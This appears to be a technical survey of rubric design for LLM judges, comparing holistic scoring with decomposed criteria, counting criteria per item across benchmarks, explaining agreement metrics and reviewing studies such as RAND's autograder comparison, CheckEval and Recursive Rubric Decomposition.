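# How Many Criteria an LLM Judge Needs: Missing Sub-Concepts, Redundancy and Agreement with Human Judgement

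## Decomposed rubrics and what the number of criteria counts

An LLM judge, which some papers call an autorater or autograder, is a large language model that grades text. A researcher gives it the text, grading instructions and usually the question the text answers, and it returns a score or a choice. Its main attraction is cost. In *PaperBench*, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce published machine-learning research, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found that human experts took tens of hours to grade a single attempt, while their LLM judge graded one for about 66 dollars. Because the judge replaces human raters, researchers usually test it by its human agreement, meaning how closely its scores or preferences match theirs.

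An LLM judge can give one overall verdict or several separate ones, depending on its grading instructions. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and then return a single whole number from 0 to 100. This is a holistic judgement because the judge returns only one verdict, even though the prompt names four qualities. With a decomposed rubric, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and a rule (the aggregation) combines the verdicts into one score.

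*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, adapts three levels from educational assessment. Holistic rubrics yield one overall judgement, analytic rubrics score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no statement. "Decomposed" covers both analytic and atomic rubrics. The borderline case is a judge that reads a checklist but returns one number. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás et al., 2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese chats, classes this as holistic, which seems right because a 7 out of 10 doesn't show which checklist items the answer failed. *Prosa*'s own judge reads the same kind of checklist and returns a yes or no for every item.

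### One health answer, three rubrics

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot, "I take lisinopril for high blood pressure. Can I take ibuprofen for back pain?" The people who rate the answers care about whether an answer is correct, complete, and clear. These are the sub-concepts, the distinct parts of what raters mean by quality.

As one question, the rubric reads: "How good is this answer, from 1 to 5?"

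It splits into three yes-or-no criteria: "What the answer states is medically correct"; "It includes what the patient needs to know to decide safely"; and "A patient without medical training could follow it."

As nine criteria, it might read:

1. What the answer states about ibuprofen is true.
2. What it states about lisinopril is true.
3. What it states about taking the two together is true.
4. Any dose it gives is right.
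5. It contains no factual errors.
6. It agrees with current medical guidance.
7. A pharmacist would find nothing to correct.
8. It includes what the patient needs to know to decide safely.
9. A patient without medical training could follow it.

Seven of the nine criteria concern correctness. The first four split it into parts, but criteria 5 to 7 are mostly redundant.

With equal weights, an answer that makes only true statements but omits the risk to the kidneys and is full of clinical jargon scores 1 out of 3 on the short rubric (33%) and 7 out of 9 on the long one (78%). The difference comes only from the rubrics, because the answer and the judge's reading of it are the same. Coverage, the share of important sub-concepts that at least one criterion addresses, is complete in both. The long rubric has far more redundancy, meaning criteria that measure what others already measure, and this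 gives correctness extra weight even though each criterion counts equally. Dropping the clarity criterion from the short rubric would instead reduce coverage, and jargon would no longer lower an answer's score.

### Pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison

All three versions use pointwise scoring, where the judge grades one answer at a time. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed. Either method works with either kind of rubric, since a judge can also compare two answers criterion by criterion.

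Pointwise verdicts carry more information than pairwise preferences. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalises this by giving each criterion *j* a weight *w_j* and a verdict *z_j*, which is 1 if the answer satisfies the criterion and 0 if not. The normalised score is the sum of *w_j z_j* divided by the sum of *w_j*. Scoring two answers with the same rubric gives a preference between them, but the preference alone does not show which criteria either answer met. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) also converts scores to preferences. Its judge rates each output from 1 to 5, the higher score wins, and the winner is compared with the human label.

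The problem with converting scores into preferences is that many pairs tie. *PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests whether judges can tell apt from inapt use of a user's personal history, ran both methods on the same 403 pairs of responses. When judges scored each response from 1 to 5, the right response scored higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%, so only 1.1% were ranked the wrong way round. When judges compared the two responses directly, they chose the right one in 89.0% of pairs. *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, also found that pairwise judging matched human preferences better than scoring did, by up to 18 points when the judge saw no worked examples.

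The number of criteria can also affect how often scores tie. Three equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allow four possible totals, and nine allow ten. A longer rubric can therefore separate more pairs because its scale is finer, even if the extra criteria add nothing that people care about.

### Six things that papers count

K here is the number of criteria in the rubric the judge uses to grade one item. Both a single question about overall quality and a rubric whose only criterion is "the answer is correct" can be treated as K = 1. The second is narrower, so a study that starts its count at 1 needs to state which it used. Published counts often refer to something other than K.

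The number of criteria in a whole dataset is easily confused with the number in one item's rubric. For *ResearcherBench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), experienced AI researchers wrote a separate weighted rubric for each of 65 research questions, with one researcher drafting and another reviewing. The rubrics contain 931 criteria in total, but each answer is graded on an average of 14.3. In *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric grading, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) use a chemistry exam with 27 criteria across four questions, so each student's answer to a question is graded on six to eight.

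Other benchmarks apply one list of criteria to every item. CHARM-100, which Rao and Callison-Burch built to test their framework, contains 100 chatbot conversations, all judged on the same six criteria. *L2-Bench* (2026), on language teaching, mixes the two designs. Some criteria apply to every task, some to all tasks that require the same teaching skill, and some to only one task. K for an item is then the total number of criteria that apply to it.

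A rubric usually has far fewer sub-concepts than criteria. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, sorts its criteria under six broad headings, such as explicit requirements and communication quality, but has 20 to 43 criteria for each prompt. The number of sub-concepts also depends on how finely they are divided. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) studies rubrics for due diligence, the checks that lawyers and bankers make before one company buys another. It draws 48 broad types of requirement and 2,263 fine ones from the same 16 tasks. A single criterion can also contain several facts. *FinProBench* (2026), on financial analysis, accepts a criterion that names four risk measures and gives a point for each. It does not split everything into single facts because complex tasks would then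 need more than 1,000 items.

Some rubrics are trees. In PaperBench, the top node is the overall goal, and the branches divide it into smaller parts, down to leaves that the judge marks pass or fail. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total. Starace and colleagues list between 94 and 2,551 nodes per paper, but these counts include parent nodes as well as leaves. They add up to 11,218, about a third more than the number of nodes the judge grades.

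The number of criteria may also count candidates, which are the criteria a model proposes before anyone merges or discards them. In an experiment in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), K takes the values 1, 5, 10 and 20, but it counts the candidates generated for each training pair, before a later step organises them into a hierarchy. The finished rubric may have a different size. Karkehabadi and colleagues generated pools of 336 to 478 candidates for tasks where the experts' own rubrics had 58 to 73 criteria. For Prosa, a model wrote an average of 12.9 criteria per conversation, and 8.6 remained after the authors removed those that every system passed, that every system failed, or that had other problems.

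The word "rubric" also causes confusion. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks from work and daily life, uses it for a single pass-or-fail requirement, so its "4,014 rubrics" are individual criteria, an average of 19.8 per task.

The number of criteria, K, is separate from the number of points on the scoring scale. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) graded health answers for completeness on a 3-point scale, on a 5-point scale, and with a checklist specific to the question. They describe these as increasing levels of granularity, but only the checklist raises K, because each scale returns one score for one quality. Their name for the 5-point version, "Analytical-Rubric", can mislead readers who take "analytic" to mean several criteria. The choice of scale also affects agreement with people. Across six benchmarks, *Grading Scale Impact on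 LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges agreed best with people on a 0–5 scale and worst on 0–10. Comparing one 10-point question with ten yes-or-no criteria therefore changes both the scale and the number of criteria.

### Counts in use

The table lists the number of criteria per item. The averages near the low end come from *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for following complicated instructions.

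| What the judge grades | Criteria per item | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations (CHARM-100) | 6, the same for all | Rao and Callison-Burch |
| Instruction following, three categories | means 6.08, 7.44 and 9.81 | He and colleagues |
| Chats in Brazilian Portuguese | mean 8.6 after filtering | Malaquias Junior and colleagues |
| Answers to AI research questions | mean 14.3, range 6–21 | Xu and colleagues; range from Rao and Callison-Burch |
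| Reports on work and everyday questions | mean 19.8 | *LifeSearch* |
| Research reports on mixed topics | mean 26, stated range 20–43 | Sharma and colleagues |
| Financial analysis | median 43, range 38–49 | *FinProBench* |
| Due-diligence documents, four tasks | 58–73 | Karkehabadi and colleagues |
| Replications of AI papers | mean about 416 leaves | Starace and colleagues |

Annotators for AdvancedIF could write up to 20 criteria per prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch took 402 single-turn prompts from AdvancedIF, and these have between four and nine criteria each, with a mean of 7.44. They chose this subset partly because the number of criteria varies least in it.

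Larger tasks tend to have longer rubrics. *FinProBench* gives a formula of about ten criteria per level of difficulty, but it fits only at the top of the scale. Difficulty 5 has 49 criteria, while difficulty 2 has 38 instead of the 20 the formula predicts. Sharma and colleagues count their high average number of criteria as a strength because it makes the evaluation more fine-grained, but as the health example shows, added criteria do this only if they cover something new. The table also provides no evidence on the common claim that an intermediate number of criteria agrees best with human judgement, since testing that requires experiments that vary K on the same items.

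### Measures of agreement

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the answer that people prefer. Random guessing would give about 50%. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) reports that, on 2,000 pairs of search-result sets, the model matched the human verdict on 68.7% when it scored usefulness directly and on 79.3% with a rubric. The way ties are counted can change the figure a lot. *PersEvalBench* counts a tie as a failure, and giving half credit instead would raise its accuracy from 63.0% to about 81%.

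Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It equals (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*), where *p_o* is the observed rate of agreement and *p_e* is the rate expected by chance. If a judge and a doctor agree on 80% of answers and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.6. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction is large when nearly every answer gets the same verdict. On one chemistry criterion, Rao and Callison-Burch report 93.1% accuracy over 29 student answers and a kappa of zero. A judge would get those figures by marking all 29 answers as "met" when 27 were. Weighted kappa, used for graded scales, penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

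Macro F1 handles the same problem differently, by averaging the F1 scores for each class of verdict with equal weight, however rare the class. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For "met", precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of truly met cases that it finds. An F1 of 0.90 on "met" and 0.50 on "not met" therefore gives a macro F1 of 0.70. The judge that always answers "met" would score 0.96 on "met" and 0 on "not met", for a macro F1 of 0.48.

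The three correlations compare scores rather than verdicts, and all range from −1 to 1. For example, people might score four health answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, while the judge scores them 10, 20, 90 and 30.

- Pearson correlation measures how close the two sets of scores come to a straight line: 0.47 here, pulled down by the stray 90.
- Spearman correlation uses only the rank order: 0.80, since the judge has swapped the top two answers and nothing else.
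- Kendall correlation takes the pairs in the same order, subtracts those in opposite order and divides by all pairs: (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

Measured agreement can also depend on whether a study compares single criteria or total scores. In a sample run in *Autorubric*, with 11 texts on the Industrial Revolution and five criteria, the judge reached 92.2% accuracy and a mean kappa of 0.85 on the criteria, but the three correlations for the total scores were between 0.64 and 0.67. Eleven texts are too few to support a general conclusion. Judges and humans can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. When the judges and the clinicians in DeLucia and colleagues' study both called a health answer incomplete, their reasoning fully aligned in only 24.6% of cases.

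## Deciding whether to split a judgement into criteria

A single overall judgement (K = 1) is the easiest rubric to write and takes the least compute to run. In several published tests it also matched human judgements more closely than a split rubric did, so it is the natural option to test first. Other studies report gains from splitting, but their baselines differ, and some of the gains shrink when the single judge gets the same help as the split one.

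### RAND's comparison of grading methods

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, provides the most direct evidence against splitting. It compares five grading methods. The simplest is the single rubric, which gives the judge the whole scoring guide and asks for one score. Two methods split the judgement. In criteria decomposition, a model turns the scoring guide into a tree of weighted criteria and subcriteria. In the list-of-items method, the judge answers yes or no to each item on a list, in separate calls, and the score is the number of yeses. The other two methods keep one judgement and rewrite the prompt, either by asking a model to improve it (metaprompting) or by using DSPy, software that searches for better prompts.

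The four benchmarks, all with expert grades, were 235 school essays (PERSUADE), 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests (HarmBench), 48 answers about biology techniques (BioTAQ), and 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA (TwistDNA). Five models served as judges. The measure was normalised mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' as a fraction of the scale. On the essays' scale of 1 to 6, being one point off is an error of 0.2.

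RAND's headline result is that the single rubric cut this error by 9 to 25 percentage points. However, that figure compares judge models, not rubrics. The baselines were Prometheus 1, an older open model fine-tuned for grading, and the small GPT-4.1 nano, and both of them also used a single rubric. The comparison that bears on splitting holds the judge fixed, and Dev and colleagues ran it for criteria decomposition on two benchmarks. Lower is better:

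| Judge | Essays, single | Essays, split | Harmful requests, single | Harmful requests, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 |

Splitting the judgement into criteria raised the error in all ten cases. On the essays, the increase was at most 4.4 points, and the confidence intervals overlap for the two GPT-4.1 judges. On the harmful requests, the increase was between 9 and 25 points.

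This is good evidence against one way of splitting, but weaker evidence against splitting in general. Each benchmark had only one tree, with six subcriteria for the essays and nine for the harmful requests. A model wrote the trees, and an algorithm chose the weights that best fitted 85 synthetic examples. Dev and colleagues suspect overfitting to those examples, and their results are consistent with that. With trees of the same shape, the three judges they tried had errors of 0.09 to 0.11 on synthetic essays and 0.14 to 0.18 on real ones.

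The two benchmarks also favour a single score. The experts who graded the essays gave one overall score from the same guide, so a judge using the single rubric follows the same procedure. The guide for harmful requests has rules that disqualify a response outright. For example, a harmful response that isn't what the user requested does not count, however detailed it is. A weighted average can't enforce such a rule reliably, because high scores on other criteria can offset the failed one. This may explain much of the large loss on that benchmark, although RAND did not test it.

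The list-of-items results are more mixed. On the biology answers, both methods use the experts' own lists of 1 to 22 items, so the main difference is that one makes a single call and the other makes one call per item. Separate calls lowered the error for the three smaller judges (from 0.263 to 0.155 for Claude 3.5 Haiku) and raised it slightly for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, but with only 48 answers, most of these differences are within the margin of error. On the DNA task, separate calls raised the error for all five judges. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default and suggest trying the list of items only for small judges or long lists. Their judges date from 2024 and 2025 and include no reasoning models, so the exact numbers may not carry over to current judges.

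One overall question may do so well because developers train models on human preferences, as Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) point out. A model that rates the coherence of a text may therefore already apply something close to people's own standard. Written criteria then add little, and poor ones could pull the judge away from that standard. How much a detailed rubric helps is less clear. Dev and colleagues cite Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues in one chapter as evidence that detailed rubrics help modestly, and in another as evidence that they don't.

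### CheckEval: many questions instead of one score per quality

The best-known result in favour of splitting comes from *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which tested 12 judges on human ratings of summaries (SummEval) and chat replies (Topical-Chat). People wrote a few yes-or-no questions for each quality, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?", and GPT-4o added more and filtered them. The score for a quality is the share of its questions that the judge answers yes.

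The baselines were G-Eval and SEEval, prompting methods in which the judge rates each quality on a numerical scale. In SEEval, the judge first writes a short explanation. The human ratings cover four qualities per dataset, such as coherence and fluency, and the baselines already give a separate score for each rather than one overall score. CheckEval replaces each of those scores with 20 to 35 questions, so the study shows what happens when a fairly narrow judgement is split further.

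Averaged over the 12 judges, switching from G-Eval to the checklist raised the Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.40 to 0.48 on summaries and from 0.48 to 0.56 on chat replies. The Pearson correlation on chat replies rose more, from 0.43 to 0.55. The paper's table of averages swaps G-Eval's Spearman and Pearson figures for chat replies, as the results for individual judges show. The usual summary of a gain of about 0.10 matches the average of the Spearman gain on summaries (0.08) and the Pearson gain on chat replies (0.12). The checklist's gains over SEEval were 0.07 to 0.09.

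The results behind this average varied widely between judges. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.24 to 0.41 on summaries and from 0.11 to 0.46 on chats. Mistral Large, the judge that agreed best with people, rose only from 0.52 to 0.55 on summaries and from 0.64 to 0.65 on chats. Two judges did worse on chats with the checklist than with G-Eval. So the judges that benefited most were those that were bad at giving a single score.

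CheckEval also did worse than G-Eval on the fluency of poor summaries. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the checklist following the benchmark's definition of fluency, which is based on grammar and formatting, while the human raters often went by how readable the summary was overall. Unlike a single score, a checklist built from the written definition leaves no room for that kind of judgement.

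The larger gain is in agreement between judges. The abstract reports an improvement of 0.45, which matches the average gain in Krippendorff's alpha over G-Eval across the paper's groups of models. Alpha and Fleiss' kappa both measure agreement among several raters, corrected for chance. Over all 12 judges, alpha rose from 0.09 to 0.48 on summaries and from 0.06 to 0.45 on chats. Fleiss' kappa rose less, from 0.19 to 0.48 on summaries and from 0.34 to 0.45 on chats.

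Part of the higher agreement between judges using checklists comes from the answer format, since two judges agree more easily on yes or no than on a number from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues checked this by converting G-Eval's scores to two values. Its kappa on summaries rose from 0.19 to 0.28, but most of the gap with the checklist remained. The higher agreement supports the claim that checklist scores depend less on the choice of judge. It doesn't show that they are closer to human opinion, because judges can agree while making the same mistake.

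### Four criteria for search relevance

In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) split a different judgement, the relevance of a passage to a search query, graded from 0 to 3. Their judge grades the passage on exactness, topicality, coverage and contextual fit, with a separate prompt for each. It then receives the query, the passage and the four grades in a fifth prompt and gives one relevance label. The baselines include three published prompts for judging relevance directly, one of which is UMBRELA.

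Farzi and Dietz mainly test whether their labels rank competing search systems as human labels do, rather than whether the two sets of labels agree on individual passages. Their method came first in an open challenge on this measure, with a Spearman correlation of 0.9919 between the two rankings, against 0.9914 for the runner-up. Its lead over the direct prompts is also small. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, four criteria scored 0.994 and UMBRELA 0.989 on the newest of three test collections, and UMBRELA was very slightly ahead on the other two. Farzi and Dietz treat differences within 0.005 as ties. With FLAN-T5-large, a much smaller model, the four criteria beat UMBRELA on all three collections but clearly beat the best direct prompt on only one.

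It is also unclear whether having four criteria matters. When Farzi and Dietz used the grade for topicality alone as the relevance label, the correlation on the newest collection was again 0.994. On the 2020 collection, exactness, coverage and contextual fit each scored 0.984 alone, while all four criteria together scored 0.972. Farzi and Dietz argue for keeping all four because no single criterion was best everywhere. But someone who compared only the full method with UMBRELA could easily credit the split for a result that one well-worded question can achieve.

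The labels agree with human judgement much less than the rankings do. Only 39% matched the human label exactly, and kappa was 0.3 for separating irrelevant passages from all others. Among the labels that were off by two or more, 92% were too high. A judge that overrates results from every search system can still rank the systems correctly, so a near-perfect ranking is weak evidence that the judge is right about a particular passage. The method was also about 5.4 times slower than UMBRELA with Llama 3 8B.

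### The same criteria can help or hurt

The format of the verdicts can determine whether splitting helps. In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) tested judges on BigCodeReward, where people saw two programs written for the same request and chose the better one or called a tie. On 3,785 pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-32B matched the human choice 60.4% of the time when it made a single overall comparison.

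They then had the judge write criteria for each request with an existing method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, which breaks broad criteria into finer ones and filters out those that overlap or conflict. Accuracy fell to 55.0% when the judge checked each program separately against the criteria and the program with the higher weighted total won. Accuracy was 61.8% when the judge compared the two programs directly on each criterion and then made a final choice with those verdicts in view.

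The drop from 60.4% to 55.0% may not be due to splitting, because the pointwise version also gave up the side-by-side comparison that the single judge and the human raters had. Separate verdicts can also leave the two programs tied, as separate scores often did in *PersEvalBench*. The final step does not explain the drop, because pointwise criteria followed by an overall comparison reached 53.3% at best. When the side-by-side comparison was kept, splitting gained 1.4 points, or about 53 more correct pairs out of 3,785. Simpler generated rubrics did worse than the pointwise version, at 47.5% to 50.3%.

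Li and colleagues' full system, which uses human labels, reached 66.3%. They set aside a fifth of the dataset, had a stronger model summarise where the single judge and the human voters disagreed on that portion, and gave the summary to the split judge as guidance. They also gave it to the single judge, which few studies do. The table shows accuracy with and without the guidance, including on WebDevJudge, a second benchmark not used to write it.

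| Test set | Single judge | Split judge | Single judge with guidance | Split judge with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeReward | 60.4% | 62.2% | 64.4% | 66.3% |
| WebDevJudge | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.7% | 68.7% |

The paper's main improvement on BigCodeReward is 5.9 points, from the first column to the last. A single judge that gets the guidance achieves about two-thirds of this, and splitting adds the remaining 1.9 points. On WebDevJudge, splitting adds 3.0 points without guidance but only 1.0 with it.

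Marcheggiani and colleagues (2026) found no gain from splitting over a fair baseline, and traced earlier gains to human labels that the split methods had used as training data. HD-Eval, an earlier method that Lee and colleagues include in a wider comparison, shows how this can happen. It breaks the evaluation into fine criteria and then trains a regression model on human preferences to combine them. If it beats an untrained single judge, the improvement could come from the criteria or from the training.

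### What a fair single-question baseline needs

A fair test of splitting a judgement changes only whether the judge gives separate verdicts. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) is a good model for the design, although it splits evidence rather than criteria. It studies judges that check claims and pick a side when the evidence conflicts, even though their instructions allow a verdict of "conflicting". In one condition, the judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave its verdict under the same instructions as before, with its list added. This corrected 88 of the 193 errors across four judges. In one count, though, it removed 17 wrong choices of a side but introduced 11 wrong verdicts of "conflicting", so an experiment should count new errors as well as corrected ones.

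For rubrics, four things need to match.

The same model should judge in both conditions. If a stronger model wrote the criteria, the single judge should be given those criteria too. Otherwise the comparison partly measures the effect of the stronger model's writing.

The single-verdict judge (K = 1) is worth running in two versions. One asks only for overall quality, and the other includes the full text of every criterion but still asks for one verdict. If the second does better, the information in the criteria helps. Only a further gain from asking for separate verdicts is a gain from splitting. The single-verdict and split judges should also receive the same reference answers, program outputs and worked examples, and give their verdicts in the same form. If people compared pairs, both judges should compare pairs.

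A split judge may use many times more compute than a single judge. CriterAlign made about 20 criterion verdicts per pair of programs, then repeated each one with the programs in the opposite order. A single judge could use a similar amount of compute to answer several times, in both orders, and combine the answers. Lee and colleagues tried a small version of this by averaging three G-Eval answers from Mistral Large on the chats. It made almost no difference, but three answers are far fewer than 20 to 35 questions, and this judge had little to gain anyway.

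Any human labels used to write criteria, choose weights or set thresholds should also be available for improving the single judge's prompt or calibrating its scores. Farzi and Dietz, for instance, used human judgements from a development set to tune the thresholds for one version of their method, which adds up the four grades. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) compares other ways of improving a judge, and keeps the comparison fair by giving every method the same 256 human labels and the same items, across six judges and four benchmarks. The final test needs human labels that weren't used to develop either method.

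The simplest way to give a single judge human labels is to put labelled examples in its prompt, but an unbalanced mix can inflate the scores it gives. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the mix of "yes" and "no" examples shown to a judge that accepts or rejects answers to questions about videos. Showing mostly "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy of the same answers by 26.8 points on one benchmark, without making the judge agree better with people. Showing mostly "no" examples had no such effect. The paper recommends balancing the examples, averaging over at least four random selections of them, and also reporting the judge's results without examples.

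### Splitting for reasons other than accuracy

A split rubric is sometimes worth having even if it agrees with people no better than a single score does. Its clearest use is diagnosis. If a chatbot's average score falls from 80% to 70%, separate verdicts can show whether the chatbot became less accurate or just less clear, which a developer needs to know. They also let a student or job applicant who disputes a grade point to the criterion that the judge got wrong.

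Separate verdicts also expose the judge's mistakes. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a criterion asked whether the user could change a program's settings while running it. Neither program allowed this, yet the judge gave the point to one of them. A person reading the list can find that error and discard the criterion.

This benefit is lost if the verdicts are simply averaged and nobody looks at them individually. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) reports that splitting failed when the parts were summed into one score, and succeeded when they were used to sort candidate answers into groups. The experiment was small, with 30 questions in one of its main comparisons, but the point applies to any rubric with requirements that an answer must meet. A medical answer that recommends a dangerous dose should fail however clearly it is written, and a separate verdict on the dose makes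 that rule possible.

A split rubric may also suit a team that expects to change its judge model, because CheckEval's judges agreed much more closely with each other. The extra cost is often small. Grading 47 essays with RAND's single rubric and GPT-4.1 cost about 19 cents, so even 20 calls of the same size per essay would cost about 8 cents an essay. The extra calls matter more when the judge grades millions of outputs, or when someone is waiting for the answer.

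A judgement split into criteria for any of these reasons still needs to be checked for accuracy. A detailed report with wrong details is worse than a plain score, because people are more likely to act on it.

### A short decision procedure

1. Decide what the verdicts are for. If someone will act on individual criteria, or if some failures must decide the result, plan to split and use the steps below to find out what it costs in agreement.
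2. Collect human labels in the form the judge will produce, either scores or preferences, and set some aside for the final test.
3. Run the two single-verdict prompts, one with only the overall question and one with the full text of the criteria. Keep the one that agrees better with people on the labels that are not set aside.
4. If that agreement is good enough for the purpose, and nobody needs separate verdicts, stop at K = 1.
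5. Otherwise, write a short split rubric and run it with the same model, information, compute and human labels. It is most likely to help if the judge is a small model or the scoring guide is a long list of separate facts.
6. Compare the two on the labels set aside, item by item. Keep the split rubric if the gain is clearly larger than chance and worth the extra cost, or if the separate verdicts are useful and any loss in agreement is small enough to accept.

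## Writing rubrics of different sizes

To find out whether 5 criteria work better than 20, a researcher needs rubrics of both sizes for the same task. Every way of producing them changes something besides the number of criteria, K, and that other difference may cause any change in the judge's agreement with humans.

### Five ways to change K

The most obvious way to write rubrics of different sizes is to ask a model for exactly K criteria, as *Auto-Rubric as Reward* does for its candidates. But the model writes a new list each time, probably with broad criteria if asked for 3 and narrow ones if asked for 20, so the short rubric isn't a subset of the long one. A fixed number can also make the model pad the list when the question is simple. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen et al., 2026) avoids padding by asking for at least three criteria and telling the model to stop once they cover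 the question, but the model then chooses K.

Ranking a long list and keeping the first K criteria gives nested rubrics, since the top three are always among the top six. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a bank of criteria from about 36,600 preference pairs and keeps the six with the highest weights for each new question. Because the best criteria come first, average quality falls as K grows, which is a drawback for an experiment on K. A ranking that scores each criterion alone can also put near-duplicates at the top, but Sun and colleagues' training method penalises such redundancy.

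Drawing K criteria at random from a long list, and averaging over many draws, removes the effect of the ranking. Small draws can miss whole sub-concepts, but they miss fewer when the list is very redundant. In *CDRRM* (2026), deleting criteria from model-written rubrics changed accuracy by at most 0.42%. Most of those rubrics had at least seven criteria.

Splitting breaks broad criteria into narrower ones, and merging combines narrow ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) compares human-written criteria for health answers at three levels: five general ones such as accuracy and completeness, 37 more specific ones shared across many questions, and criteria written for each question. Moving to a more general level usually lowers K, but it also removes content, because "the answer is complete" doesn't specify which facts the answer needs. Joining the narrow criteria word for word keeps the content, but the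 judge must then assess several points in one verdict.

### Random subsets and splitting on the health answer

In the nine-criterion rubric for the ibuprofen question, seven criteria concern correctness, one completeness and one clarity. Of the 84 ways to draw three of the nine, only 7 cover all three sub-concepts, and 35 cover only correctness. Average coverage is 56% at K = 3, 78% at K = 6 and 100% at K = 9. An experiment with these draws would probably find that agreement rises with K. That result would not show that three criteria are too few, because the hand-written rubric of three has full coverage.

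Splitting can start from that short rubric. Its second criterion, "It includes what the patient needs to know to decide safely", could become three:

- It says that ibuprofen can work against the blood pressure drug.
- It warns that taking the two together can harm the kidneys.
- It suggests a safer painkiller.

K rises from three to five, and the criteria still cover all three sub-concepts. The earlier answer, which was true but full of jargon and left out the kidneys, scored 1 out of 3 (33%). If it meets the other two new criteria, it now scores 3 out of 5 (60%), or 56% if each new criterion has a third of the old one's weight. The score rises because the answer now earns partial credit for completeness, but the patient still lacks a fact needed to decide safely.

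### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, automate splitting with a method called Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). Its premise is that a criterion that many answers meet does little to tell them apart. For each question, it works as follows:

1. A model reads the question and eight sample answers and writes a first list of yes-or-no criteria. In the main experiments, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote four of the answers.
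2. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model writes exactly two narrower criteria to improve on it.
3. A misalignment filter discards criteria that favour answers from a weak model (Llama 3 8B) over answers from a stronger one (GPT-4o).
4. An overlap filter discards a new criterion if an existing one already covers at least 70% of its meaning, or if it is only a narrower or broader version of an existing one. A similar check removes criteria that contradict others.
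5. The cycle repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals in total.

RRD then assigns weights, and its best-performing version adjusts them for correlation between criteria.

The misalignment filter relies on the stronger model's answers being better. Shen and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail where people prefer caution or brevity, and they recommend switching the filter off in such cases. Splitting a criterion is supposed to produce narrower versions of it, but the published pseudocode keeps the original, so the overlap filter would reject any new criteria that were simply parts of it. Most of the original criteria are missing from the final lists in the paper's examples, so RRD presumably drops them before the overlap check.

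On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with two answers each, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 within three rounds. Shen and colleagues argue that the final size reflects the task's complexity, but results in *Rubricon* (2026) suggest that it may depend more on the method than on what experts think the task needs. Across four datasets, the average length of experts' rubrics ranged from 7.4 to 30.5 criteria, while the average for RRD's ranged only from 23.4 to 26.7. RRD's rubrics were longest on the dataset where the experts' were shortest.

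### RRD's results

The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy as the judge on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, where the better answer is the objectively correct one, and on about 10,200 human preference pairs from the PPE collection.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written from the question and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
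| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| RRD, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Naively generated criteria lowered accuracy on JudgeBench by 12.7 points, to below the 50% expected from guessing. Ties may be part of the reason. The judge prefers an answer only if its total score is higher, so generic criteria that both answers meet can lead to ties. If ties count as errors, they could push accuracy below 50% even when the criteria don't favour the wrong answer.

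The size of this loss depends on the judge. Qian and colleagues found that criteria written from the question alone lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's score on JudgeBench from 63.1% to 58.6%, but in another comparison they raised the score of the much larger Qwen3.5 from 77.1% to 80.6%. Qian and colleagues also list a fall from 57.4% to 41.5% for Llama 3.1 405B, but these figures are identical to Shen and colleagues' for the same judge, so they are probably not an independent replication.

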